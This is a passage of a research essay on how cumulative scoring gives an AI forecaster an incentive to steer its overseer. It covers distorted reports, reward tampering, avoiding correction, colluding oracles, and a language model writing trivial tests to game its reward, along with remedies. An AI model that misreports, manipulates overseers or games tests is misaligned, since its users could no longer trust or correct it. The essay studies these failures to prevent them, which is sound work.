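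The test is exact only for a system that finds the best policy after every change and changes its behaviour only for a higher reward, and real systems can fail to meet these conditions. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end. By the behavioural test, it had not been trying to get the coin, although training had rewarded it for doing so. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that training on immediate rewards may not produce a system that reasons only about them. A per-question forecaster could therefore have learned an aim that involves later questions, even though its scoring gave it no incentive to do so.

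A test for intent that changes the outcome can also change other things that affect a model's behavior. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, it did so. It refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, which they identified by name. GPT-4 may have refused because the added sentence made it clear what the instructions were for, but taken literally, the test implies that it had intended to teach the user. Telling a forecaster that its next question is fixed could likewise change its answer for reasons unrelated to steering that question.

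Removing the incentive is still useful, because a forecaster that steers the analyst only as a side effect doesn't adapt its forecasts to keep doing so. Suppose the analyst becomes more cautious and investigates any forecast below 49 dollars. The cumulative forecaster with a best estimate of 46 raises its forecast to 49, since losing 9 points is still better than losing 24. The forecaster that was only steadying the shares has no reason to change its forecast of 48, so the analyst investigates the retailer.

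## How large the distortion is in a two-question model

Under cumulative scoring, the two-question diagram admits a control incentive on the next question, but it doesn't show how far this would move a forecast. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes software that runs the graph tests. The paper lists a quantitative version as a likely extension.

Calculating the size of the distortion requires specific numbers, so we invented the two models in this section, although published results explain much of what happens in them.

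### A forecast stated as a probability

Suppose the analyst asks whether the retailer's sales rose in the quarter that has just ended. The figure is not public yet, but no forecast can change it. The system's best estimate is that sales rose with probability 0.7, and it reports a probability p. The reward is 1 − (Y − p)², where Y is 1 if sales rose and 0 if they didn't. An event with probability 0.7 has a variance of 0.21, so the average reward is

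0.79 − (p − 0.7)²

In the earlier share-price example, the system reported 1 instead of the self-consistent 2/3 because its report influenced the outcome. That can't happen here, so any distortion has to come from the second question.

A high report reassures the analyst, who is then more likely to ask something routine. The next question is easy with probability 0.2 + 0.6p and hard otherwise. An easy question is about an event with probability 0.95, and a hard one is about an event with probability 0.5. If the system answers honestly, it scores an average of 0.9525 on an easy question and 0.75 on a hard one, a difference of 0.2025.

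Under per-question scoring, only the first reward counts for the first answer, so the best report is 0.70. Under cumulative scoring, the system maximises

0.79 − (p − 0.7)² + 0.75 + 0.2025 · (0.2 + 0.6p)

Raising p by one unit would add 0.6 × 0.2025 = 0.1215 to the second reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(p − 0.7) = 0.1215, so the best report is about 0.761.

With this report, the system loses 0.0037 on the first question and gains 0.0074 on the second. The chance of an easy question rises from 62% to about 66%. The firm would have trouble noticing the distortion because it would need about 230 settled questions like this one before the gap between the reports and the actual frequency reached two standard errors.

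If the first report affects n later questions in the same way, the gain is n times as large and the formula becomes

shift = ½ × slope × reward gap × n

The slope is the increase in the chance of an easy question per unit of p, which is 0.6 here.

### Why a small benefit is enough

Raising the report by d above the honest report of 0.7 loses d² and gains 0.1215d. For d = 0.01, the loss is 0.0001 and the gain is about 0.0012, or twelve times as much. A smaller benefit would not remove the incentive, because the loss grows with the square of the shift while the gain grows in proportion to it. If a unit of p gained only a tiny amount b, any upward shift smaller than b would still produce a net gain, and the best shift would be b/2.

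The argument also applies to smooth proper scoring rules other than squared error. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, the expected loss from misreporting under a proper scoring rule is a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex curve and one of its tangent lines. A smooth curve and its tangent are almost the same near the point where they touch, so a slightly dishonest report loses almost nothing.

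Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, derive a general formula. Their reporter earns a proper score for accuracy plus a separate benefit that depends on the report. For instance, an AI system might state how confident it is in a plan and get permission to act if the figure is high enough. When the benefit is small and smooth, two approximations hold:

- The best report moves by the slope of the benefit divided by the curvature of the score.
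- The score lost is half the square of that slope, divided by the curvature.

Cumulative scoring fits this model if we treat the expected later score as the separate benefit. Squared error has a curvature of 2, which gives the ½ in the shift formula. The formula is exact in this example because the benefit is a straight line. A logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and its curvature is different at each probability. Scoring both questions that way gives a best report of 0.755, so the choice of scoring rule makes little difference here.

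Lovén and Tarkoma also point out that, under squared error, a straight-line benefit shifts every report by the same constant. An analyst who knew the constant, here 0.061, could subtract it to recover the honest figure. This works even if the analyst subtracts it before choosing the next question, because the slope is still 0.6. But the analyst would have to know both the slope and the reward gap, and would probably know neither.

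Rounding removes the smallest distortions. If reports come in hundredths, the smallest possible lie lowers expected reward by 0.0001, so lying is worthwhile only if the gain per unit change in p is more than 0.01. In this model, a system with a best estimate of exactly 0.70 would stay honest if the reward gap were below about 0.017, less than a tenth of its actual size.

Similar ratios appear in work on predictions that influence their own outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under squared error, the prediction's error is at most the slope times the distance from ½. For other scores, the distance is replaced by the steepness of the honest expected score divided by its curvature. *Performative Prediction* (2020) compares a model that is optimal for the data its own predictions produce with a model chosen to take that influence into account. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ,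 where ε measures how strongly predictions shift the data, L how steeply the loss changes with the data, and γ the curvature of the loss. Even a small distance can make a large difference to the loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the first kind of model has the highest loss of any available model, by an arbitrarily large margin.

### Longer runs

The distortion grows quickly if the first report affects several later questions equally.

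| Later questions affected | Best first report | Chance that each is easy | Lost on first question | Gained on later questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.700 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.761 | 66% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.822 | 69% | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.882 | 73% | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.943 | 77% | 0.059 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 0.090 | 0.182 |

With five later questions, the formula gives 1.004, so the system reports the maximum probability, 1, for something that is false 30% of the time. It would also report 1 for any event with a probability above about 0.696, so subtracting a constant no longer recovers the honest figure.

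The scoring rule matters more for distortions of this size. Under a logarithmic score, the penalty for being certain and wrong is unlimited, so the report never reaches 1. With five later questions, it is about 0.87.

The table also assumes that the first report's influence doesn't fade, which is probably unrealistic for an analyst who reads a new forecast every day. If the influence halves with each question, even an endless run counts for no more than two questions (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and the report never exceeds 0.822. A long run therefore produces a large distortion only if one answer has lasting effects, for example by changing which company the analyst covers for the rest of the month.

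### The control incentive as a number

We can also use the model to calculate the control incentive on the next question, which exists if the report changes expected reward through its effect on that question. The definition requires every variable to have finitely many values, so we restrict reports to multiples of 0.01. With one later question, the only optimal report is then 0.76.

Suppose the report stays at 0.76, so the first score is unchanged, but the analyst chooses the next question as if the report had been 0. The chance of an easy question then falls from 0.656 to 0.2, and the expected total falls by 0.456 × 0.2025, or about 0.092. Because this difference is not zero, the system has a control incentive on the next question.

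The figure of 0.092 depends on the report chosen for comparison, so it measures neither the distortion nor what the system earns by steering. If the analyst responds as if the report had been 0.70, the total falls by only 0.007, and half of that offsets what the system lost on the first question by reporting 0.76.

### When the analyst uses a cutoff

So far the analyst has responded gradually. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies cases where the forecaster's benefit jumps at a threshold. In its example, a mayor will rent a banquet hall for a ceremony if the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold, and will otherwise hold it in the park. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the mayor rents it. A forecast below the threshold earns the forecaster nothing extra, however close it is.

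Boutilier bounds how far such an expert's report will be from the truth by comparing the same loss in score and gain from misreporting. If the gain is at most g and the score has a curvature of at least m, the best report is within √(2g/m) of the truth. For squared error, this bound is √g.

Suppose our analyst asks an easy question with probability 0.2 after any report below 0.90, and with probability 0.8 after a report of 0.90 or more. The system gains 0.1215 in expected score by reaching the cutoff, so it will shift its report by up to √0.1215, or about 0.35, to get there. If its best estimate is 0.7, it reports 0.90, because it loses only 0.04 from the 0.2 shift. If its best estimate is 0.5, it would lose 0.16 by reporting 0.90, so it reports 0.5. The system therefore reports 0.90 for every event whose probability it estimates at between about 0.55 and 0.90.

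Boutilier observes that a decision-maker who keeps the cutoff secret reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't eliminate it. In this model, a system that knows a cutoff exists, but thinks it equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, expects an easy question with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, the same as in the gradual version. Secrecy would therefore replace distortions of up to 0.35 for some events with a shift of 0.061 for nearly all events.

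### Answers that are simply right or wrong

Many questions allow only "yes" or "no", with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A slightly dishonest answer is then impossible, so the argument about small shifts does not apply.

Suppose the analyst asks whether the retailer's sales rose, but this time "no" is right with probability 0.7. The reassuring answer, "yes", raises the chance that a later question is easy from 0.2 to 0.8. The system gets 95% of easy questions right and 55% of hard ones.

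Answering "yes" lowers the chance of being right on the first question by 0.40, from 0.7 to 0.3. It gains 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on each later question it affects.

| Later questions affected | Expected total after "no" | Expected total after "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.04 |

With one later question, "no" is still the best answer under cumulative scoring, but there is a control incentive on that question. If the system answers "no" but the analyst chooses the next question as if the answer had been "yes", the expected total rises by 0.24. Although the answer doesn't change here, that increase is more than twice the 0.092 in the probability model.

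When two or more questions follow the first, the system does better by steering, and it gives an answer to which it assigns a 70% probability of being wrong. A firm that tested its forecaster only on pairs of questions could find every answer honest and then see steering in longer runs.

How many questions it takes depends on how sure the system is. If "no" is right with probability q, and q is above ½, saying "yes" costs 2q − 1. With n later questions affected, steering pays when

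0.24n > 2q − 1

One later question is therefore enough to make the system answer "yes" if q is below 0.62, because the system loses little by giving the less likely answer when the two are almost equally likely. Two are enough below 0.74, and four below 0.98. With five, the system answers "yes" even when it is certain that the answer is "no". In the probability model, five later questions would raise the system's reported probability of an event it knows to be false from 0 to about 0.30.

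## Design changes judged by the causal paths they cut

Per-question scoring may reduce performance somewhat, so a firm might prefer to keep training on the total and cut the paths to later rewards another way. None of the papers behind the designs below analyses a series of forecasts, so the results for that case again come from applying published tests to the two-question diagram, with invented numbers.

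### Fixed lists and settled facts

The simplest change is for the firm to write its list of questions on Monday morning and stick to it. This removes the arrow W₁ → Q₂. In the numerical model, a reassuring report no longer makes an easy question more likely, so the best first report falls from 0.761 back to 0.70.

The first forecast can still influence how the second question turns out. Suppose both questions on the list are about the retailer's share price. The best estimate for the first is 46 dollars, but a forecast of 48 would steady the shares enough to cut the standard deviation of the second price from 5 dollars to 4. Under cumulative scoring, the system loses 4 points on the first question and gains 9 on the second, so it reports 48.

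Asking only about settled facts, such as the sales figure in the numerical model, has the opposite effect. It removes the arrows from W₁ to Y₁ and from W₂ to Y₂. But the analyst still chooses which fact to ask about next, and some facts are harder to guess than others, so the shift of 0.061 in that model remains.

| Path from the first answer | Fixed list | Settled facts | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
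| A₁ → W₁ → Y₁ → R₁ | open | cut | cut |
| A₁ → W₁ → Q₂ → Y₂ → R₂ | cut | open | cut |
| A₁ → W₁ → W₂ → Y₂ → R₂ | open | cut | cut |
| A₁ → W₁ → Q₂ → A₂ → R₂ | cut | open | cut |
| A₁ → W₁ → Q₂ → A₂ → W₂ → Y₂ → R₂ | cut | cut | cut |

With both changes, the first answer has no path to the second reward, so cumulative scoring gives it the same incentives as per-question scoring.

The two-question diagram leaves out one possible path. A real forecaster might read the news or the analyst's notes before giving its second answer, which adds an information link from W₁ to A₂ and opens the path A₁ → W₁ → A₂ → R₂. An alarming first forecast could then lead the analyst to collect data that help with the next question. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that if every path from a variable to a reward passes through the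 agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. They consider this incentive desirable in many cases, but they mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more. A forecaster with this incentive might exaggerate bad news to get better data.

Both restrictions have serious drawbacks. With a fixed list, the analyst can't follow up on an alarming forecast, which is one of the main reasons to have an analyst. The list also has to cover the whole run. Writing a new list every Monday after reading last week's forecasts restores the path through the choice of questions if training maximises the total for the month. The firm could allow extra questions and leave their scores out of the total for earlier answers, but the answer to an extra question might still move a price that is on the list.

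Restricting questions to settled facts rules out most of what a firm wants from a forecaster, which is information about the future. The record that the firm checks answers against also has to be settled. If the retailer's accountants still have judgements to make before they publish the sales figure, a widely read forecast could influence that figure. And the firm has to check every answer. If it audits a company only after an alarming answer, it never finds out when a reassuring one was false.

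### Counterfactual scoring over a run

A counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. Suppose the firm adds up the rewards over a run and randomly decides, separately for each question, whether the answer goes unread. The first answer earns nothing if the analyst reads it, but it can still lead the analyst to ask an easier second question. The answer to that question may go unread and earn reward.

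Let u be the probability that an answer goes unread. In the numerical model, shifting the first report by d costs d² if the first answer goes unread, so the expected cost is u·d². The shift pays off only if the analyst reads the first answer and does not read the second, so the expected gain is u(1 − u)·0.1215·d. Both expressions contain the factor u, which cancels, and the best shift is

½ × 0.1215 × (1 − u)

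| Chance that an answer goes unread | Shift in the first report |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary cumulative scoring) | 0.061 |
| 1% | 0.060 |
| 10% | 0.055 |
| 50% | 0.030 |
| 90% | 0.006 |

A 1% chance that an answer goes unread would suit a firm that wants to use its forecasts, but it provides almost no protection. To halve the shift, the firm would have to leave half of the answers unread.

Armstrong faced a similar objection when he presented the design online. A reader imagined an oracle that gives the same harmful answer to every question. Even if the answers usually go unread, somebody eventually reads one, and the oracle then gets the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic, so the oracle has no incentive to influence anything after the current episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer. Asked whether this just assumed that the AI would "play nice", he answered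 that designers choose the reward, so they can define it and train on it one episode at a time. This is a good answer when each question is scored separately, but it doesn't help a firm that sums rewards over separate draws, because the system then maximises a total that includes rewards from later questions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke do allow a sum, but in their version a single random draw covers all the questions:

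R = I_E · (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ)

Here Sᵢ is the score on question i, and I_E is 1 if nobody reads any of the answers and 0 otherwise. If somebody reads an answer, all the rewards in that set are 0, so that answer can't lead to a later reward. The shift in the first report is therefore zero.

The firm has to submit the whole set of questions at once for this to work. If the analyst asked follow-up questions under the same draw, a question that clearly responded to the first forecast would reveal that somebody had read it. The system could then infer that none of its answers would earn reward, so it would have no reason to answer well. A shared draw also makes training data arrive in rare, large batches. A firm that submits one set a month and leaves 1% of sets unread would wait about eight years, on average, for the first one it could train on.

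Another reader suggested that the oracle should answer as though all its future answers would also go unread. Armstrong objected that such a world is very unlikely and its users would be very frustrated. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of going unread, the probability of ten unread answers in a row is 10⁻²⁰, so the firm would almost certainly never see a case to learn from.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the unread answers into the system's planning model, where people always see a blank screen. The system predicts what would happen in that case, chooses the answer that best fits the prediction, and shows it to real people. Holtman describes this for one question at a time. In a run of questions, the same substitution would remove A₁ → W₁ and A₂ → W₂ from the planning model, along with every path that goes through a reader.

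Learning to predict what people do after a blank screen is difficult because the records almost always show them reading an answer. Holtman suggests using records of people who had just received the answer to a different question, since that answer told them nothing about the current question. This is less suitable for our analyst, because even an answer to a different question affects what the analyst asks next.

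### Path-specific objectives

Another approach leaves the analyst free to ask anything and changes how the firm calculates later rewards. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed it for what they call delicate parts of the world. These are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs. The designer doesn't try to say which beliefs are good, and instead removes the agent's incentive to influence them:

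1. Choose a default action, and estimate the value that the delicate variable would have after it.
2. Calculate the reward for each possible action with the delicate variable held at that value, while the action affects everything else as usual.
3. Train the agent to maximise this reward.

To protect the choice of the next question from steering, the firm would credit the first answer with the second score the system would get on the question the analyst would have asked after a default forecast. Suppose the default in the numerical model is 0.5. In the calculation, the second question is then easy with probability 0.5 whatever the system actually reports, so the best first report is 0.70. The second answer is still scored on the question the analyst actually asks.

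A path-specific objective cuts the same arrow as a fixed list of questions, W₁ → Q₂, but only in the calculation of reward. The path from the first forecast through the market to the second price stays open. If the calculation also excludes the first answer's effect on the later market, that answer can't change the later reward terms, and the objective becomes equivalent to per-question scoring. A path-specific objective is therefore worth the extra work only if the firm wants to keep some of the first answer's effects on later rewards.

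#### Estimating what would have happened

Most of the extra work goes into the first step, for which Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods:

- **Policy baseline:** simulate what would happen under a policy that the designer trusts. The firm could simulate what the analyst would ask after reading forecasts from an older system.
- **State baseline:** use a rule for how the variable normally changes, such as the order in which the analyst usually works through companies.
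- **Fixed state:** keep the variable at its starting value. The analyst could write down the next question before reading the forecast.

The estimate must not depend on anything the answer affects. If the firm asked the analyst *afterwards* which question would have come next, the forecast might influence the reply, and the incentive would return.

Experiments often can't confirm that the estimate is right. Farquhar and colleagues cite a result from earlier work on causality that experiments can't identify the effect if some variable downstream of the action lies both on a path that the design cuts and on a path that it keeps. W₁ is such a variable because it leads to the second reward through both the next question and the market. Drawing the analyst and the market as separate nodes would solve the problem, but only if the analyst doesn't trade. In a simulation, the designer can make the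 further assumptions needed. An inaccurate estimate still removes the incentive as long as it doesn't depend on the answer, although it may train the system towards a worse policy.

#### What happened in simulations

In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective, whose reward is calculated as if the person were still on the short route, takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short route. Similarly, a forecaster with a path-specific objective wouldn't steer the analyst towards an easy question, but it would still answer whatever question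 came next as well as it could.

In Farquhar and colleagues' second test, neural networks recommended articles to ten types of simulated user. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and users who clicked came back more often. The researchers protected the users' preferences but not their loyalty. Compared with ordinary training, preferences changed less, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and there was no meaningful loss of accuracy. The method added less than 15% to training time.

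Preferences still changed, even under random recommendations, because seeing an article was enough to change them. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the remaining influence does little harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They say it seems hard to prove. For the forecaster, the firm would have to find out whether an honest forecast could still lead analysts away from questions they ought to ask.

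### Rewarding predicted results

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a path-specific objective that holds the user's preferences at their starting value.

The firm could score each forecast against a separate model's predicted price instead of the actual price. This removes the arrow from Y to R for every question, so the system no longer gains by moving prices. The next question still affects R, because it determines which prediction the second answer has to match.

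The incentive to get an easy question may still become much weaker. With actual prices, the water company question was worth 24 points more than the retailer question. If the separate model gives a single figure for each company and the forecaster can work out both, the forecaster scores 0 on either question and gains nothing by steering. If the model's figures for the retailer are hard to predict, a gap between the two scores remains.

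The larger problem is that this reward teaches the forecaster to reproduce the other model's predictions. A firm with a model good enough to serve as the standard could use that model instead. The approach makes more sense for a recommender, since the click model only has to evaluate a post, while the agent has to find good posts among many.

Everitt and colleagues suggest keeping the effects of earlier posts out of the click model by training it to predict how each post would do if the user saw it alone. The nearest equivalent for share prices is to train on weeks when the firm published no forecast, so the firm would again have to withhold some of its answers.

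A first answer could also affect later rewards through the scoring rule. If the firm relaxes its rule after a bad month, a forecaster trained on total reward might gain by causing a bad month. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that evaluate all future results by the rule in force when they act. This removes the arrow from the later rule to the reward. But the later rule still determines how the agent will act later, so the agent may have an incentive to keep the rule from changing.

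One example is a grid on which an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a rule that mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits its user, the user corrects the rule. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later actions avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though its present rule would govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

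### Sealed episodes

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes cutting the path to the outside world physically. The system runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, the operator types replies and rewards, and the system maximises its total reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the remaining steps earn a reward of 0. All the rewards for that episode are therefore fixed before an answer can affect anything outside.

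In the forecasting diagram, this change stops an answer from affecting the market while the system can still earn reward, but the answer can still affect the person in the room. If the analyst is the operator and asks several questions in one episode, the path A₁ → W₁ → Q₂ → Y₂ → R₂ stays open, and a reassuring first answer can lead to an easier second question. To close that path, the firm would need to use a fixed list of questions or allow only one question per episode. Between episodes, the operator may act on the system's answers and return with different questions, but the rewards for those questions don't count towards the earlier episode.

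An operator in a sealed room can't score a forecast of next week's share price without staying inside for a week and getting the price from outside. The room would work better for questions about settled facts, such as the retailer's unpublished sales figure, which the operator could bring in a sealed envelope and open after the system had answered.

When several oracles work on one problem, Armstrong and O'Rourke also require each reward to be final before the next oracle answers. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so that an answer takes 10 bits to express, but the designers trust no message longer than 5 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. Otherwise, the two oracles might collude on a dangerous combined answer.

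Cohen and colleagues warn that a diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the system has to learn where its reward comes from. It might learn that the reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models fit the evidence equally well. But the second gives the system a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that will later alter the stored number.

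Their remedy is to assign a model a lower prior probability the more memory it needs to predict events during an episode. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. They prove that, with a severe enough penalty, the system will very probably end up using only models that give it no reason to influence the outside world. The proof assumes that the harmful models need more memory, for which they offer only suggestive evidence. The full algorithm also requires far too much computation to run.

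A forecaster could make the same mistake about its own scores. If the firm sometimes corrects old database entries before training, the system might learn that its reward is whatever the database contains when training starts, and that later answers or events can change it. To prevent this, the firm would need to lock each score as soon as the outcome is settled.

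## Experiments on learners meant to ignore later questions

A forecaster scored on each question separately gets no credit for how its answers affect later scores. The answers still have those effects, and a training method could respond to them even though the reward formula leaves them out. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests to find out which methods do this. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as a forecaster's effect on what the analyst asks next.

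### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* from the learner otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour.

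Suppose the firm judges its forecaster by the average score for the month but trains it on one question at a time. Steering the analyst towards easy questions would raise the average, so there is an incentive to steer. The incentive should stay hidden as long as training gives an answer no credit for later scores, but a change of training method could reveal it. Even then, the forecaster might not act on it, for example because it can't work out which forecasts calm the analyst.

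Developers often hide incentives from a learner on purpose. For example, a classifier would do better on its final test if it memorised the test data, so developers keep those data out of training. Krueger and colleagues use this example to distinguish their experiments from work on causal diagrams. The diagrams help to identify which incentives are present, while the experiments test which of them a particular algorithm finds.

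When a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, its behavior doesn't show whether the incentive was hidden from it or was revealed but the learner was too weak to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A wrong prediction that makes the next one easier

In the prediction test, a learner predicts two numbers at every step and receives no input. Both targets have a mean of 0, so predicting 0 for both gives the lowest expected squared error. The second target always has a variance of 1. The first target is exactly 0 if the learner's previous prediction for the second was above 0.5, and otherwise has a variance of σ².

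A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes σ² from the error at the next step. So if σ² is above 0.25, a learner that is always wrong about the second target has a lower total error than an honest one. The forecaster in the running example faces the same choice when an overly calm first forecast leads to an easier second question.

The basic learner adjusts its two predictions by gradient descent on the current error. Its predictions for the second target stayed near 0, so it passed the test.

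Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes every learner's settings. In this test, the researchers ranked learners by their error on the last step of the interval. Each learner still trained only on its current error, but in large populations many learners came to predict more than 0.5 for the second target.

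### A prisoner's dilemma with one's past self

In the reward test, the learner cooperates or defects at each step, and its reward depends on its choice at that step and the one before.

| This action | Previous action: defect | Previous action: cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | −½ | ½ |
| Cooperate | −1 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½. The earlier prisoner's dilemma between successive forecasts has the same structure, with an honest forecast as defection and a raised forecast as cooperation. Cooperation is therefore the unwanted behaviour, and a learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

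The basic learner has one parameter, which sets its probability of defecting, and it can't see its previous action. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, using a discount factor of 0, and it almost always learned to defect. When they added population-based training, learners often failed to learn to defect.

Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and short intervals give the selection step more chances to copy it. The firm in the earlier example, which trains several forecasters and keeps the one with the best average score, runs the same risk.

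### Longer periods and correlated behaviour

Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations for the failures and test each with a separate algorithm.

One explanation is that selection works over a longer period than the learner's own training. A learner that cooperates throughout an interval ends it in a good position. To test this, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE optimiser, which adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over the last T steps. The learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1. Any sufficiently powerful outer optimiser that counts reward over several steps may therefore reveal the incentive, even if it doesn't copy learners.

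But population-based training also produced cooperation when the interval was a single step, which this explanation doesn't cover. The other explanation is that a learner's present behaviour is correlated with its past behaviour. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

The appendix illustrates this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One starts to defect and earns ½, so the algorithm copies it over another learner. At the next step, the original defector earns −½ because it defected on the previous step, and only the new copy earns ½. The algorithm then copies the new defector over the old one, so defection doesn't spread to the other three. A step later, both defectors earn −½ while the cooperators still earn 0, so selection now works against defecting.

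Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 to test correlation without any selection. This learner keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action. It takes the action with the higher average 90% of the time and chooses at random the other 10%.

If the current action were independent of the previous one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the learner would defect. But a learner that usually repeats itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Cooperating can then look as good as defecting. In 3 of 5 runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. This resembles the non-causal reasoning in which an agent treats its choice as evidence about its earlier choices, although the learner only calculates averages.

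To produce the failure, however, the researchers had to give the learner an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and start it in the state that follows cooperation. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. Even with one, it failed in only 10 of 30 runs, a total that includes the first five. Where it did fail, it also failed in much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

Q-learning sometimes failed this test, although Langlois and Everitt found that it ignores a supervisor's overrides. A firm therefore can't rely on an algorithm to be short-sighted in general, and would need to test it on the specific incentive that the firm wants to hide from the algorithm.

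### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. They ran one copy of the environment per learner and moved every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then benefits the next learner in that environment instead of itself. Because selection compares learners with one another, helping a rival lowers the cooperator's own chance of being copied.

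Swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the basic learners in both tests, and no Q-learning run ended with a learner that mostly cooperated. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The firm could apply the same idea by giving each analyst a different forecaster for every question. A forecaster that calmed an analyst would then pass the easy question to a competitor. This would work only if the forecasters competed. If the firm trained them as a team on their combined score, the easy question would still benefit the team.

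### A simulated news recommender

The third experiment had ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step one reader arrived, and a small neural network chose the top article and learned to predict what the reader would click. Seeing an article always increased that type of reader's interest in the topic. Readers who liked the top article also became more likely to return. The network could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by ending up with a more predictable audience.

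Krueger and colleagues compared 20 trials with population-based training to 20 matched trials without it. Population-based training made accuracy rise faster, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. The audience typically narrowed to one type of reader within a few hundred steps.

Faster learning could explain some of the extra change, so Krueger and colleagues compared change at the same accuracy. The trials with selection showed less change than the ordinary ones below 60% accuracy and more above it. They take this as a sign that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

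The 60% threshold is hard to interpret because accuracy reflects how narrow the audience is as well as the learner's skill. The results also depended on the simulation's settings, and held when the audience started out roughly evenly divided and readers' loyalty changed faster than their interests. Still, if stronger learners find incentives that weaker ones miss, a firm could test a small forecaster, see no steering, and then get steering from a larger one trained the same way.

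In this simulation, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in the audience when the researchers used population-based training. Without that training, it mainly slowed learning. The researchers suggest that the copies had become too different, so the best recommendations for one audience were wrong for the next. A firm that rotates its forecasters among analysts who cover different industries could have the same problem.

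### Language models that set their own tests

In the 2025 paper *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar and colleagues compared long-sighted and short-sighted training on larger learners. The myopic part works like per-question scoring. The reward for each action can include approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, to keep the agent useful over several steps. The estimate must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

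Farquhar and colleagues use the path test to prove that only the agent trained on the sum has a control incentive on later states and rewards, as in the two-question diagram. The MONA agent still has a reason to influence the overseer, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is.

In the experiments, both kinds of agent received the same reward at every step. They differed only in whether rewards from later steps also counted towards earlier actions.

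#### Easy tests

In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, wrote ten test cases for a problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. The tests therefore determined how hard the second task was, much as the first forecast affects the next question.

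After about 500 training steps, the model trained on the sum was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that required sorting a list, it tested only a list already in order and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model used varied tests and wrote a program that sorted the list.

Over ten runs of each method, the MONA model on average earned less measured reward but did better on held-out tests. Both models tried the easy-test strategy during training, so the MONA model could have learned it.

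#### Hidden messages

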